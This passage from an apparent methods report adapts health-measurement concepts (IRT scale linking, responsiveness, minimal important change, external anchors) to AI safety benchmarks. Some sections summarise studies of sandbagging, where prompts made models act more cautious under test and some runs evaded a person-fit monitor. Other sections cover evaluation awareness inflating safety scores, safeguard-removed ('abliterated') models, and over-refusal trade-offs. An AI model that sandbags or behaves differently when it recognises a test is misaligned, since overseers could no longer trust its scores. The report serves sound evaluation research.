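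These results are informative because they were checked against harder items. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used pairwise judging to rank models on saturated benchmarks, but in a knockout tournament that needs fewer comparisons. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every pair. However, the reference ranking also came from a language-model judge, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right. Chen and colleagues caution that a wider spread of scores is not evidence of validity. On HumanEval, a method that ranked all eight models in one call spread the scores almost ten times as widely as the original benchmark did, yet agreed with full pairwise judging at only 0.69.

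None of these experiments tested safety behaviour. The cybersecurity results bear directly on dangerous-capability tests, but refusal may work differently. A model that writes clean code on an easy task probably has skills that help on a hard one, but a model that declines a plain request for a bomb recipe may still comply when someone disguises the request as fiction. A refusal also gives a judge less to read, since it often consists of one short message. In the experiments, removing the models' messages from the transcripts had no significant effect on prediction in any of the four domains, while removing their reasoning increased the error in three. If the developer can see the reasoning before a refusal, signs of hesitation there might improve prediction, but a judge might equally reward a model for sounding careful.

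Researchers could settle this with the same design. They could take requests that the safest reference models all refuse, show a judge only the refusals, and test whether the judge can predict refusal rates on harder, disguised requests.

### Adding harder items and linking the scales

Harder items give scores room to rise again, but a drop from 97% on the old version to 70% on the new one doesn't show whether the model changed. Testers can make the two versions comparable by keeping some items in both. Psychometricians call these "anchor items", but this report calls them "shared items" because the anchor used to help set a minimal important change (MIC) is something different.

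Suppose testers keep 50 items and replace 350. They fit an IRT model to each version, and the shared items have an average difficulty of −1.2 on the old scale and −2.0 on the new one. If all items discriminate equally well, adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale converts it to the old scale. If the units also differ in size, testers need to multiply by a constant as well as add one. Alternatively, they can hold the shared items at their old values and estimate only the new ones. The transcript study used a similar method, keeping item parameters fixed so that abilities from different half-years stayed on one scale.

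Models that take both versions of a benchmark can link them, as shared items can. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that models can answer every item in a large pool, which people can rarely do, and that this makes the links between parts of a benchmark more robust. A developer who still has version 1 of a model can run it on the new items. This matters after saturation because shared items that every model passes link the versions poorly. Any sufficiently low difficulty fits the answers to these items, so their difficulty can't be estimated precisely. Testers should keep the old items that current models still sometimes fail, or include weaker models that fail more of the old items.

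A link also fails if some shared items become easier or harder relative to the others. If 10 of the 50 items have leaked into the new models' training data and become two units easier for them, the average difficulty falls by 0.4 units and the link overestimates the new models' ability by the same amount. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a check for a similar problem in translated benchmarks. The check uses the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks to align each language with English, then tests the rest for any shift that remains. Testers could apply the same check to successive versions of a safety benchmark.

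When only total scores are available, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits one rising curve per benchmark and puts them on a common ability scale. The method assumes that every benchmark ranks the models in the same underlying order, apart from an optional correction. That is a poor assumption for refusal and over-refusal, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found to be negatively correlated.

Little evidence has been published on how results from different versions of a benchmark relate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version thus corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so adding a constant would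 not make the two comparable. With seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions, more than most developers have for a safety benchmark.

Even with a good link between the scales, an SDC or MIC established on the old scale doesn't apply to the new one. Testers can estimate a new SDC by running two versions of a model on the new items and counting the changes. A new MIC is harder to set, because a five-point gain represents different changes in ability at different places on the scale. With equally discriminating items of a single difficulty, a rise from 67% to 72% is a gain of 0.24 units, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. On a new version whose items are 2.6 units harder, the first gain would be from 13% to 16%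 and the second from 40% to 58%. An old MIC of five points therefore becomes three points for one model and eighteen for another, and testers have to use the outside standard again to find out which change matters.

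## Responsiveness to real changes in safety

Harder items and linked scales give scores room to rise or fall, but they don't ensure responsiveness, which is the ability of a benchmark's scores to change when a model's safety changes. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) treat responsiveness as a form of validity that applies to a change in score rather than to a single score.

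A benchmark can be reliable without being responsive. If its questions test whether models know which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, it may consistently rank models by their knowledge, but a model's score might not change if a developer removed its safety training. Responsiveness also differs from the size of a change in score, which can be large because the model changed a lot or because the benchmark exaggerates small changes.

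### Two statistics from health research

Health researchers have often measured responsiveness with one of these ratios:

standardised response mean = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

Guyatt's index = mean change in a treated group / standard deviation of the changes in a stable group

Suppose a developer removes part of a model's safety training and its score on a refusal benchmark falls by 12 points. When the developer reruns the unchanged model, the differences between runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. Guyatt's index is 12/2, or 6, so the fall is far larger than chance variation between runs.

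The standardised response mean requires several models, because it divides the average change in score by the standard deviation of the changes. If the same intervention lowers ten models' scores by 12 points on average, and the standard deviation of those changes is 8, the standardised response mean is 1.5. It would be much higher on the same benchmark if all ten scores fell by almost the same amount.

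Researchers disagree about the numerator of Guyatt's index. *Assessing responsiveness of the EQ-5D-3L, the Oxford Hip Score* describes the numerator as the average change that a treatment produces. But it then uses the smallest important difference, much as Mokkink and colleagues use the minimal important change (MIC). With a MIC of five points, the index in the example would be 2.5, regardless of the intervention's effect.

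The index's denominator also needs care when the subject is a model, because a model that answered identically on every rerun would have a standard deviation of zero and an infinite index. To generalise beyond the items in the benchmark, a tester should divide by the standard error from a paired comparison.

### Predicting the change in advance

An index of 6 doesn't show that the benchmark measured the change correctly. If other evidence shows that the altered model complies with almost every harmful request, its score should have fallen from 67% to nearly zero. A fall of only 12 points would mean that the benchmark missed most of the change.

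Mokkink and colleagues object to the standardised response mean and other effect sizes because these statistics measure how much an intervention changed the scores, not how good the instrument is. They also reject Guyatt's index because it includes the MIC, which concerns interpretability. They recommend stating hypotheses, with an expected direction and size, before collecting the data. They advise against p-values because these depend on the number of subjects.

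Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, replied that if the same patients fill in two questionnaires before and after the same treatment, any difference between the effect sizes must come from the questionnaires. He also called the number and content of the hypotheses arbitrary. The COSMIN group answered with an example in which researchers expect a treatment to have a moderate effect, and three instruments give effect sizes of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. The instrument with 0.40 fits that expectation best, and the one with 0.80 may be registering change in people who have not changed.

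Angst shows that the instruments differ, but researchers can tell which one is right only if they know what size of effect to expect. A minimum effect size cannot replace that expectation. Oude Voshaar, ten Klooster and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement properties of physical function scales validated for use in patients*, required an effect size of at least 0.30 after a treatment known to work. This minimum rules out the instrument with an effect size of 0.15 but never one that exaggerates the change. Angst's other complaint has some merit, since researchers can always choose predictions that are easy to confirm. The COSMIN group concedes that meeting a fixed criterion does not make an instrument responsive and that evidence has to accumulate.

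Developers are better placed than clinicians to run such a test, because they can change a model deliberately and keep the original for comparison:

1. Choose a change whose effect on safety is known from another source, such as human ratings of the model's answers. Add a control change that should leave safety alone.
2. Write down the expected direction and range of the score change for each.
3. Rerun the original model to measure chance variation.
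4. Run the changed models and compare the results with the predictions.

### Removing a model's safeguards

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) provides most of what a test of responsiveness needs. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with an "abliterated" version, which lacks the refusal directions that lead the model to decline requests. Five linguists rated the answers to 1,067 prompts from OpenSafetyMini, the team's own benchmark, and a language-model judge scored answers on two benchmarks.

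| Measure | Original | Safeguards removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSafetyMini, human raters | 90.6% | 58.7% | −31.9 |
| OpenSafetyMini, language-model judge | 93.1% | 63.3% | −29.8 |
| XSafety, language-model judge | 93.8% | 83.3% | −10.4 |
| SafetyBench, multiple-choice | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0 |

The human ratings confirm that the model became less safe, and the judge's ratings fell by nearly the same amount. The fall on XSafety was only about a third as large, mostly because a similar number of lost safe answers was spread over 2.6 times as many prompts. OpenSafetyMini consists of the XSafety prompts that GPT-4o predicted a model would probably decline, minus those of low quality. The published percentages fit a total of 2,800 XSafety prompts, which would mean that the model gave 292 fewer safe answers on XSafety and 318 fewer on OpenSafetyMini.

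Both falls far exceed sampling error, at about 12 standard errors for XSafety and 18 for OpenSafetyMini. A tester who had predicted a 30-point fall on XSafety would have wrongly called the benchmark unresponsive, because the prediction ignored how many of its prompts should be refused.

The average SafetyBench score did not change. Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands safety, which Kharinaev and colleagues distinguish from refusal. On that reading, testers should have expected no change, and the result is a failure only if someone uses SafetyBench to judge how safely a model behaves. Despite the constant average, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 70.5% on illegal activities, but fell from 79.4% to 69.7% on ethics and from 83.9% to 76.4% on physical health.

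The experiment covers one small model, and the paper gives the expected direction of the effect but not its size. Even so, the experiment shows that three benchmarks with "safety" in their names can respond very differently to the same change.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision. It is a poor choice of known change for testing a benchmark's responsiveness because its effect on refusal is hard to predict. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken refusal or unintentionally strengthen it. In experiments by Kharinaev and colleagues, a 4-bit method called QUIK raised Llama's OpenSafetyMini score by only 0.2 points but lowered Mistral 7B's by 8.4. Another 4-bit method, AWQ, lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7.

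Compressing Llama more severely, to 2 bits with a method called QuIP#, cut its SafetyBench score from 73.9% to 54.7%. Human raters still found 78.8% of this model's answers safe, compared with 58.7% for the version without safeguards, but SafetyBench ranked the two altered models in the opposite order. About half of the fall in safe answers under QuIP# came from errors such as gibberish and repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The lower SafetyBench score probably reflects a general loss of ability more than a loss of safety.

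Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can lower safety even when the examples are harmless. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. After each pass through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from established benchmarks. The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. For both 8-billion-parameter models, it ended close to where it began, so the same fine-tuning run could appear harmful or harmless depending on the timing of the test.

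Some of the score changes did not reflect real changes in safety. Training on two of the datasets taught the models to answer with a single letter or with yes or no, and some models then answered the safety prompts in the same way. Llama Guard 3, the main judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that these models had become more dangerous, when they had lost the ability to answer in sentences.

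The team also compared two judges on models whose answers stayed coherent. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, while the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench checks whether the model complied with the request, and their results disagreed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Anyone who uses fine-tuning as a known change therefore has to establish separately how it affected the safety of each trained model.

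### Instructing models to refuse more

An instruction is easier to control than a training run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used instructions to imitate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. In a system prompt, they told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which should raise its score on a refusal benchmark. The prompt applied to every item (uniform), only to the harm category in which the model was weakest (targeted), or only to items with a trigger phrase (triggered). They tested the model on 196 direct requests from HarmBench.

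Scores moved in the expected direction. Uniform instructions raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, and targeted and triggered instructions raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. With a discrimination of 1, an increase of 1.69 logits would take a model from refusing 67% of requests to refusing 92%. The smaller increases would take it to between 72% and 74%, a change below the smallest detectable one of about nine points for two unpaired samples of 196 items. An instruction that affects only some items should produce a small change in the total, so these results do not show that the benchmark is unresponsive.

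The team tried to detect the altered runs with two checks. One, person-fit, compares a model's answers with the pattern that item response theory (IRT) predicts from the model's estimated ability, and it needs no earlier results from that model. A model that refuses hard requests but complies with easy ones fits badly. The team set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| Instruction applied to | Plain prompt | Persona prompt | Incentive prompt | All runs flagged |
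|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
| Weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |

The person-fit check missed most uniform runs because a model that is more cautious everywhere resembles an ordinary, stricter model. The other check compares a model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together flagged 94–97% of runs of each type. Using both checks cannot lower the false-positive rate, so together they also flag at least 10% of ordinary models.

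Another check compares individual answers with stored ones to detect whether a provider has swapped the model. It identified 13 of 14 distinct models, using 500 items for each.

The experiment is an incomplete test of responsiveness because the researchers measured the effect of their instructions on each model's behaviour only with HarmBench itself. If a model ignored its instruction, there was no change for the checks to detect, yet the run would count as a miss. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models prompted to do so.

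The model's weights were the same with and without the system prompt, so the entire shift of 1.69 is error for someone who wants to know how the model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use.

### Refusing more of everything

A model's refusal score can also rise because it declines more requests of every kind. Across 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between ability on HarmBench and ability on SORRY-Bench. Both correlated negatively, at between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score by answering harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones.

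These correlations compare different models, so they don't prove that making one model stricter will produce the same trade-off. The two abilities also share only about 45–59% of their variance (the square of the correlations), which leaves room for a model to improve on both. But the correlations are strong enough that a gain on a refusal benchmark alone is weak evidence of better judgement about harm.

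A prediction made in advance can show whether a model has simply become stricter or has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose its refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 67% to 79%, a 1.85-fold increase in the odds of refusal, and the earlier version refused 10% of harmless requests. If the model has simply become stricter, and the odds of refusing harmless requests rise by the same factor, it will now refuse about 17% of them. If it still refuses 10%, it has become better at telling the two apart.

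Testing both harmful and harmless requests also helps interpret refusal scores after compression. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) tests quantised models on SORRY-Bench and on harmless requests from real conversations. If a compressed model stops complying with both, the higher refusal score reflects a general loss of helpfulness.

### Growth in general capability

A more capable model may score higher on a safety benchmark because it understands the questions better. Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that apparent gains in safety are often by-products of greater capability, and called presenting them as safety progress "safetywashing". Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this argument in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*.

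Fitz and colleagues gave five models system prompts that described a personality, such as "extremely irresponsible" or "extremely careless", and reran several benchmarks. Prompts describing low conscientiousness reduced scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS (a test of moral judgement) and a sycophancy test, and also on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In some models, the safety scores changed while the MMLU score hardly did. Fitz and colleagues conclude that capability cannot be the only influence on the safety scores.

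Their experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement between successive commercial models comes from capability. The authors accept that a score can respond to both a prompt and greater capability. They also count lower scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, among the drops in safety-relevant measures, although a model with less such knowledge would be less dangerous. A careless persona probably makes the model answer badly without removing the knowledge, in which case the score falls without the model becoming less dangerous.

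A tester can check for this problem by increasing a model's capability while holding its safety training as constant as possible. If the safety score rises as much as it does between product releases, the change between releases may reflect differences in capability. The SafetyBench results after compression suggest the same test in reverse. A benchmark is a poor measure of safe behaviour if its score falls when a model becomes less competent but does not change when the model loses its safeguards.

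### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, describes safety scores as "optimistic upper bounds" if models detect test-like cues and change their behaviour. A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual still gets an accurate score.

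The main danger in comparing two versions of a model is that one may recognise tests more often than the other. Suppose both versions refuse 60% of harmful requests in ordinary use and 95% when they recognise a test. If version 1 recognises 20% of the items as tests, it scores 67%. If version 2 recognises 29%, it scores 70%. This is the same three-point gain as in the running example, but version 2 is no safer than version 1 in ordinary use.

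Health researchers call a similar problem response shift, a change in what a patient's answers mean. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three forms. In recalibration, the patient's internal standard changes. For example, someone who has lived with severe pain may later call moderate pain "mild". In reprioritisation, some parts of life become more or less important to the patient. In reconceptualisation, the patient comes to understand the concept being measured differently.

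The term "response shift" dates from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues, which *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes. After training meant to make them less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, yet in interviews they called the training beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the training had changed the participants' idea of dogmatism. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves immediately after rating their present selves, so that both ratings use the same standard.

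Response shift and evaluation awareness can both make the same score mean different things at two times. But patients rate their own condition, and response shift changes how they rate it. In a benchmark, a separate judge does the rating, and evaluation awareness changes the behaviour that the judge sees. A closer equivalent of recalibration is a judge that becomes stricter between tests, which testers can prevent by keeping the judge's version fixed. Patients also keep their new standard in daily life, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave differently as soon as the test is over.

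A tester who still has the old version of a model can check whether a safety gain carries over to ordinary use by running both versions on the same requests, once in the usual test format and once disguised as ordinary use. If the gain appears only in the test format, the new version has not become safer in ordinary use. If it appears in both, evaluation awareness is a less likely explanation, though the model might also recognise the disguised requests. Asking the model to rate its old version is not a substitute for this comparison, because it would only produce more text from the system under test.

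### Reading a change in HarmBench's total score

A real change in a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret if the benchmark combines several kinds of behaviour. The HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues audited are 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The team tested whether one underlying tendency to refuse could explain how the 81 models answered these requests.

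The researchers fitted IRT models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best single-ability model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%, calculated from the published prediction error. A model with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request reached 77%, and one with seven abilities, one per subject area, did about as well. Another single-ability model reached only 63%, but a more restricted version predicted better, so the low figure probably reflects a poor fit.

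Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, but the copyright factor correlated with those two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, a model with two abilities still predicted better than a model with one in all five splits of the data, but the average probability rose only from 74.6% to 75.7%. The evidence is therefore much stronger against combining copyright with the rest than against combining direct and contextual requests.

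The audit also looked for items that favour one developer's models by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar estimated ability. When the team matched models on the single ability that the total score represents, one statistical test flagged 13 items and another flagged 17. When they matched models separately within each kind of request, the first test flagged one item and the second flagged two.

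Most of the apparent bias may therefore come from mixing different behaviours in one score. But the narrower ability estimates use the same items as the bias tests, so they can hide real differences between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer are not independent of each other. Given these limitations, the audit does not show that the developers' models behave alike.

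Because HarmBench's total combines different kinds of requests, the same gain between two versions of a model can have very different causes. If a new filter raised the copyright pass rate from 50% to 98%, the total would rise by 12 points. The gain would be real and easy to detect, but the model would comply with just as many requests for help with weapons or cybercrime as before.

A total over different behaviours can still be legitimate. Mokkink and colleagues distinguish reflective scales, whose items should all change when the underlying property changes, from formative scales, whose items together make up the property. A stress questionnaire that asks about job loss and a death in the family is formative, because one event can happen without the other. If HarmBench is a formative list of harms, a higher total still means fewer harmful answers on its items. Using that total requires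 justifying the weights, since copyright makes up a quarter of it regardless of how important copyright is compared with chemical weapons.

Separate scores for the three kinds of request would show where a change occurred, but they would be less precise than the overall score. At a pass rate of 67%, the unpaired smallest detectable change is 6.5 points for the whole benchmark, 9.2 for the direct requests and about 13 for each of the other two groups.

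## Minimal important change with an external anchor

Even if a benchmark is precise and responsive, a developer can't tell from its scores alone whether a three-point fall is worth delaying a release for. For almost forty years, health researchers have set minimal important changes (MICs) by using an anchor, an outside criterion of importance.

### From clinical difference to important change

By the late 1980s, many randomised trials used quality-of-life questionnaires as a main outcome, but explaining to clinicians what a difference of a few points meant was hard. In *Measurement of health status Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989) compared changes in score with global ratings of how much patients had changed. They used data from three studies of people with chronic heart and lung disease, with questionnaires covering breathlessness,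 fatigue and emotional function. The smallest change that mattered, which they called the minimal clinically important difference, averaged about 0.5 points per item on a seven-point scale.

The word "difference" can mean either a change within one patient or a gap between two groups. The knee-injury study by Huang and colleagues reports both. Among the 16 patients who called themselves minimally improved, fear-of-movement scores fell by 0.8 points on average, which is the change within patients. Scores rose by 0.5 points among the 17 who reported no change, so the gap between the groups was 1.3 points.

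The two figures can also differ for a benchmark, for example if the judge becomes stricter between rounds of testing. Suppose harmful updates lower a model's score by four points, while harmless updates lower it by one point because the judge is stricter. The change within a model after a harmful update is four points, and the difference between the two kinds of update is three. A developer who used three points as the threshold for raw changes would flag too many updates.

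Terwee and colleagues found that researchers still mix up these quantities. They reviewed 50 studies that reported a MIC for PROMIS, a large family of health questionnaires. Five had instead estimated a difference between groups, and ten had used only the statistical spread of the scores, which doesn't show whether a change is important.

### The Oxford Elbow Score, step by step

Iordens and colleagues estimated a MIC for the Oxford Elbow Score, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better elbows. They proceeded as follows:

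1. The patients filled in the questionnaire six weeks after entering the trial and again at three, six and twelve months.
2. They also answered a transition question, which asked them to compare the elbow with its condition at the previous questionnaire. The seven possible answers ran from "completely recovered" to "worse than ever". This question was the anchor.
3. The researchers checked that the answers correlated with the changes in score. They required a correlation above 0.29.
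4. They averaged the change in score over the 57 answers of "slightly better". The result, 8.2 points (95% interval 5.7 to 10.7), was the MIC.
5. They used the 31 answers of "no change" to estimate measurement error. These patients' scores had still varied, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, which gives a smallest detectable change (SDC) of 12.0.

The correlation in step 3 shows whether the anchor and the questionnaire concern the same thing. A threshold of 0.30 is low, since two measures with that correlation share only 9% of their variance. The social-psychological subscale of the Oxford Elbow Score still fell below it, with an absolute correlation of 0.20. Iordens and colleagues therefore say that the subscale's MIC could not be determined reliably, although their results table gives it as 11.7. Their abstract gives 11.7 as the MIC of a different questionnaire, the Quick-DASH, for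 which the table and the discussion give 3.5.

A weak anchor can make a MIC meaningless. In the knee-injury study, the patients who called themselves "much improved" had slightly more fear of movement than before (0.4 points), although the "minimally improved" group had less. The anchor was the patients' rating of their overall improvement, and a knee can recover while the fear of using it remains. The MIC of 0.8 points is therefore a poor estimate of how much fear has to fall before patients notice.

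Iordens and colleagues doubted their Quick-DASH MIC of 3.5 because earlier studies had reported values between 8 and 19, and they suspected a ceiling effect. Patients who already had the best possible score could not improve it, so their changes of zero lowered the average. A developer who estimated a MIC for improvement on a nearly saturated refusal benchmark would get too low a value for the same reason.

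According to Ramisetty and colleagues, the SDC should ideally be smaller than the MIC for both individuals and groups. The Oxford Elbow Score does not meet this requirement for individuals, because its SDC is 12.0 and its MIC is 8.2. The Oxford Hip and Knee Scores do meet it. *Revisiting minimally important changes for the Oxford Hip and Knee scores* reports MICs of 13 and 11 points and a detectable change of about 8.

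When the SDC is too large for individuals, averaging over a group reduces it. In *The Otitis Media-6 questionnaire*, Heidemann, Godballe and colleagues (2013) calculate the necessary group size as (SDC/MIC)². For the elbow score this comes to 2.1, so three patients are enough. On a benchmark, the tester can add items instead of patients. If the unpaired SDC is 6.5 points on 400 items and the MIC is 4, the tester needs about 2.6 times as many items, or roughly 1,050.

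### Three ways to calculate the threshold

Step 4 takes an average, which is the mean-change method and goes back to Jaeschke and colleagues. A second method treats the change in score as a diagnostic test and the anchor as the correct diagnosis. Deyo and Centor proposed it in 1986, according to de Vet and colleagues. For each possible threshold, the researcher calculates the share of important changes it catches and the share of unimportant changes it flags by mistake. Plotting these two rates against each other gives the ROC curve. The MIC is the threshold with the smallest sum of the share of important changes missed and the share of unimportant changes flagged.

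Suppose that a developer has tested 30 model updates on a refusal benchmark, and an anchor classes 10 of them as importantly worse.

| Threshold (fall in score) | Important declines caught | Other updates misflagged | Sum of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 10% + 40% = 50% |
| 4 points | 8 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 20% + 15% = 35% |
| 6 points | 5 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 50% + 5% = 55% |

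The MIC is 4 points, but this result is fragile because there are so few updates. If two of the important declines had been 3 points instead of 5, the best threshold would be 2. A MIC of 4 also exceeds the SDC of a paired comparison on 400 items only if fewer than about 17% of the items change.

The other two methods require the size of each fall. Suppose, consistent with the table, that the ten important declines were one fall of 1 point, one of 3, three of 5 and five of 7. The other 20 updates produced 12 falls of 1 point, five of 3, two of 5 and one of 7. If all ten important declines had been rated "slightly worse" on the anchor, the mean-change method would give a MIC of 5.4 points. Terwee and colleagues point out that this figure describes the average member of the group, whereas the MIC should mark the boundary at which a change starts to be important.

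Predictive modelling, the third method, fits a logistic regression in which the fall in score predicts the anchor's verdict:

ln(odds of an important decline) = C + B × fall

MIC = [ln(odds before seeing the score) − C] / B

For the invented updates, C is about −3.39 and B is about 0.72. Before seeing the score, the developer would put the odds that an update is importantly worse at 10 to 20, or 0.5, which is a one-in-three chance. The MIC is 3.7 points. A fall of that size leaves the chance unchanged, and a larger fall raises it.

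Both the ROC and the predictive method are biased unless about half of the subjects have changed importantly. With only a third, the estimate tends to be too low. Terluin, Pua and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the minimal important change of single-item measures*, give a correction for the predictive method:

corrected MIC = MIC − (0.8/R − 0.5) × SD × r × ln(odds)

R is the reliability of the anchor, SD is the standard deviation of the changes in score, and r is the correlation between the changes and the anchor. The constants 0.8 and 0.5 come from simulations of patient data. In the example, SD is 2.4 and r is 0.64. The corrected MIC is 4.4 points if the anchor's reliability is 0.7 and 5.3 points if it is 0.4. The same 30 updates yield thresholds from 3.7 to 5.4, depending on the method and on how reliable the developer considers the anchor.

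Published estimates diverge in the same way. In *Estimating minimal important change*, a study of a pain score in which 38% of patients had improved importantly, the ROC method gave an MIC of 2.5 points and predictive modelling gave 3.4. In *Minimal important change of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score*, only 19% had improved importantly, and the ROC method gave a negative MIC for daily activities. Taken literally, this means that a patient whose score had dropped slightly would have made an important improvement. A developer can avoid much of this problem by adding deliberately weakened versions of a model to the sample until about half of the changes are important.

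The ROC method also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit a safety decision. Heidemann and colleagues studied a questionnaire about children's ear infections and found that a cut-off of 16.7 points caught about 80% of important improvements and correctly excluded about 70% of the other children. A cut-off of 22.2 points caught about 70% and excluded about 80%. They recommend the lower cut-off when missing an improvement is the worse mistake, although it is below the questionnaire's SDC of 19.8. In the benchmark example, lowering the threshold from 4 points to 2 catches one more important decline but adds five false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed decline is more than five times as harmful as a false alarm. However, this threshold is for deciding when to act, and a two-point fall does not become important just because false alarms do little harm.

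### Candidate anchors for safety benchmarks

No published anchor-based MIC for an AI safety benchmark was found. To estimate one, a developer would first have to choose an anchor. Devji, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences*, set out five criteria for health studies. Patients should rate the anchor themselves and find it understandable and relevant. The anchor should correlate satisfactorily with the questionnaire, and its cut-off should mark a small but important change. The resulting estimate should be precise.

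All but the first criterion apply to AI safety benchmarks. The first does not because the people harmed by a model's answers rarely see two versions of the model. The anchor also must not share items or a judge with the benchmark, since either would make the two agree for reasons unrelated to safety.

**Harmful outputs in deployment.** An anchor can be an event instead of a rating. *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke* uses whether patients were discharged home. For a model, the corresponding event is a harmful answer to a real user, which matters in itself. Such answers are rare, however. If one query in 100,000 gets a harmful answer, reviewers need to check about 2.4 million queries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Changes in users, filters or reporting habits between versions can also change the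 count, even if the model stays the same. The exposure estimates by Yu and colleagues cannot replace this count, because they are calculated from the benchmark's own failure rate.

**Expert red-team effort.** The anchor here is the time that red-teamers, testers who try to make a model misbehave, need to get a seriously harmful answer. A developer might decide in advance that halving this time is an important decline. This anchor still works when a refusal benchmark has reached its ceiling, but it requires a lot of expert work. If the chance of success per hour is constant for each version, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average time from ten hours to five requires about 33 successful attacks on each version, or about 500 hours in total. Red-teamers also learn from the first version they attack, so the developer needs fresh teams or a random order. Even then, the correlation with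 the benchmark may be low, because red-teaming finds a model's weakest point, while a pass rate averages over many requests.

**Expert panels.** A panel that compares transcripts from two versions is the closest equivalent to the transition question. Patients' ratings of change often depend heavily on how they feel at the time, which Terluin and colleagues call present state bias. Heidemann and colleagues saw it in parents' ratings in their study. A panel can avoid this bias because it doesn't have to rely on memory. The developer can show it both versions' answers side by side, unlabelled and in random order. The prompts should come from outside the benchmark.

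Terwee and colleagues describe a similar procedure in which patients read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and judge whether going from one state to the other would be an important change. This needs no follow-up study. A panel of experts could likewise compare sets of answers that contain different numbers of harmful ones. The main weakness is that the panel may lack the authority to judge importance on behalf of other people. De Vet and colleagues make a related criticism of health research, that most anchors record how much patients have changed and few studies have examined whether the change is important. A panel should therefore judge both how large a change is and whether it is important.

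For dangerous-capability benchmarks, the most direct anchor is a controlled uplift trial, which measures what people can do with the model's help. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in biology. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% reached the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four people and five, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. The trial therefore neither shows a benefit nor rules out a sizeable one. A trial would need about 640 participants, four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

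An uplift trial takes a lot of effort and yields one comparison, between having a model and not having one. Estimating a MIC requires many comparisons between successive versions, each with its own change in benchmark score. Trial results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which were more than half a year old when the results appeared, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models was found. Uplift trials are therefore better suited to checking what a benchmark score means in practice than to estimating a MIC.

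Of the four candidates, only expert panels could realistically supply the hundred or so comparisons that Terwee and colleagues recommend. A company with millions of users could then check the panel's judgments of a few large changes against its deployment records. Without that check, the MIC would reflect only expert opinion about harm.

### Why one threshold does not fit the whole scale

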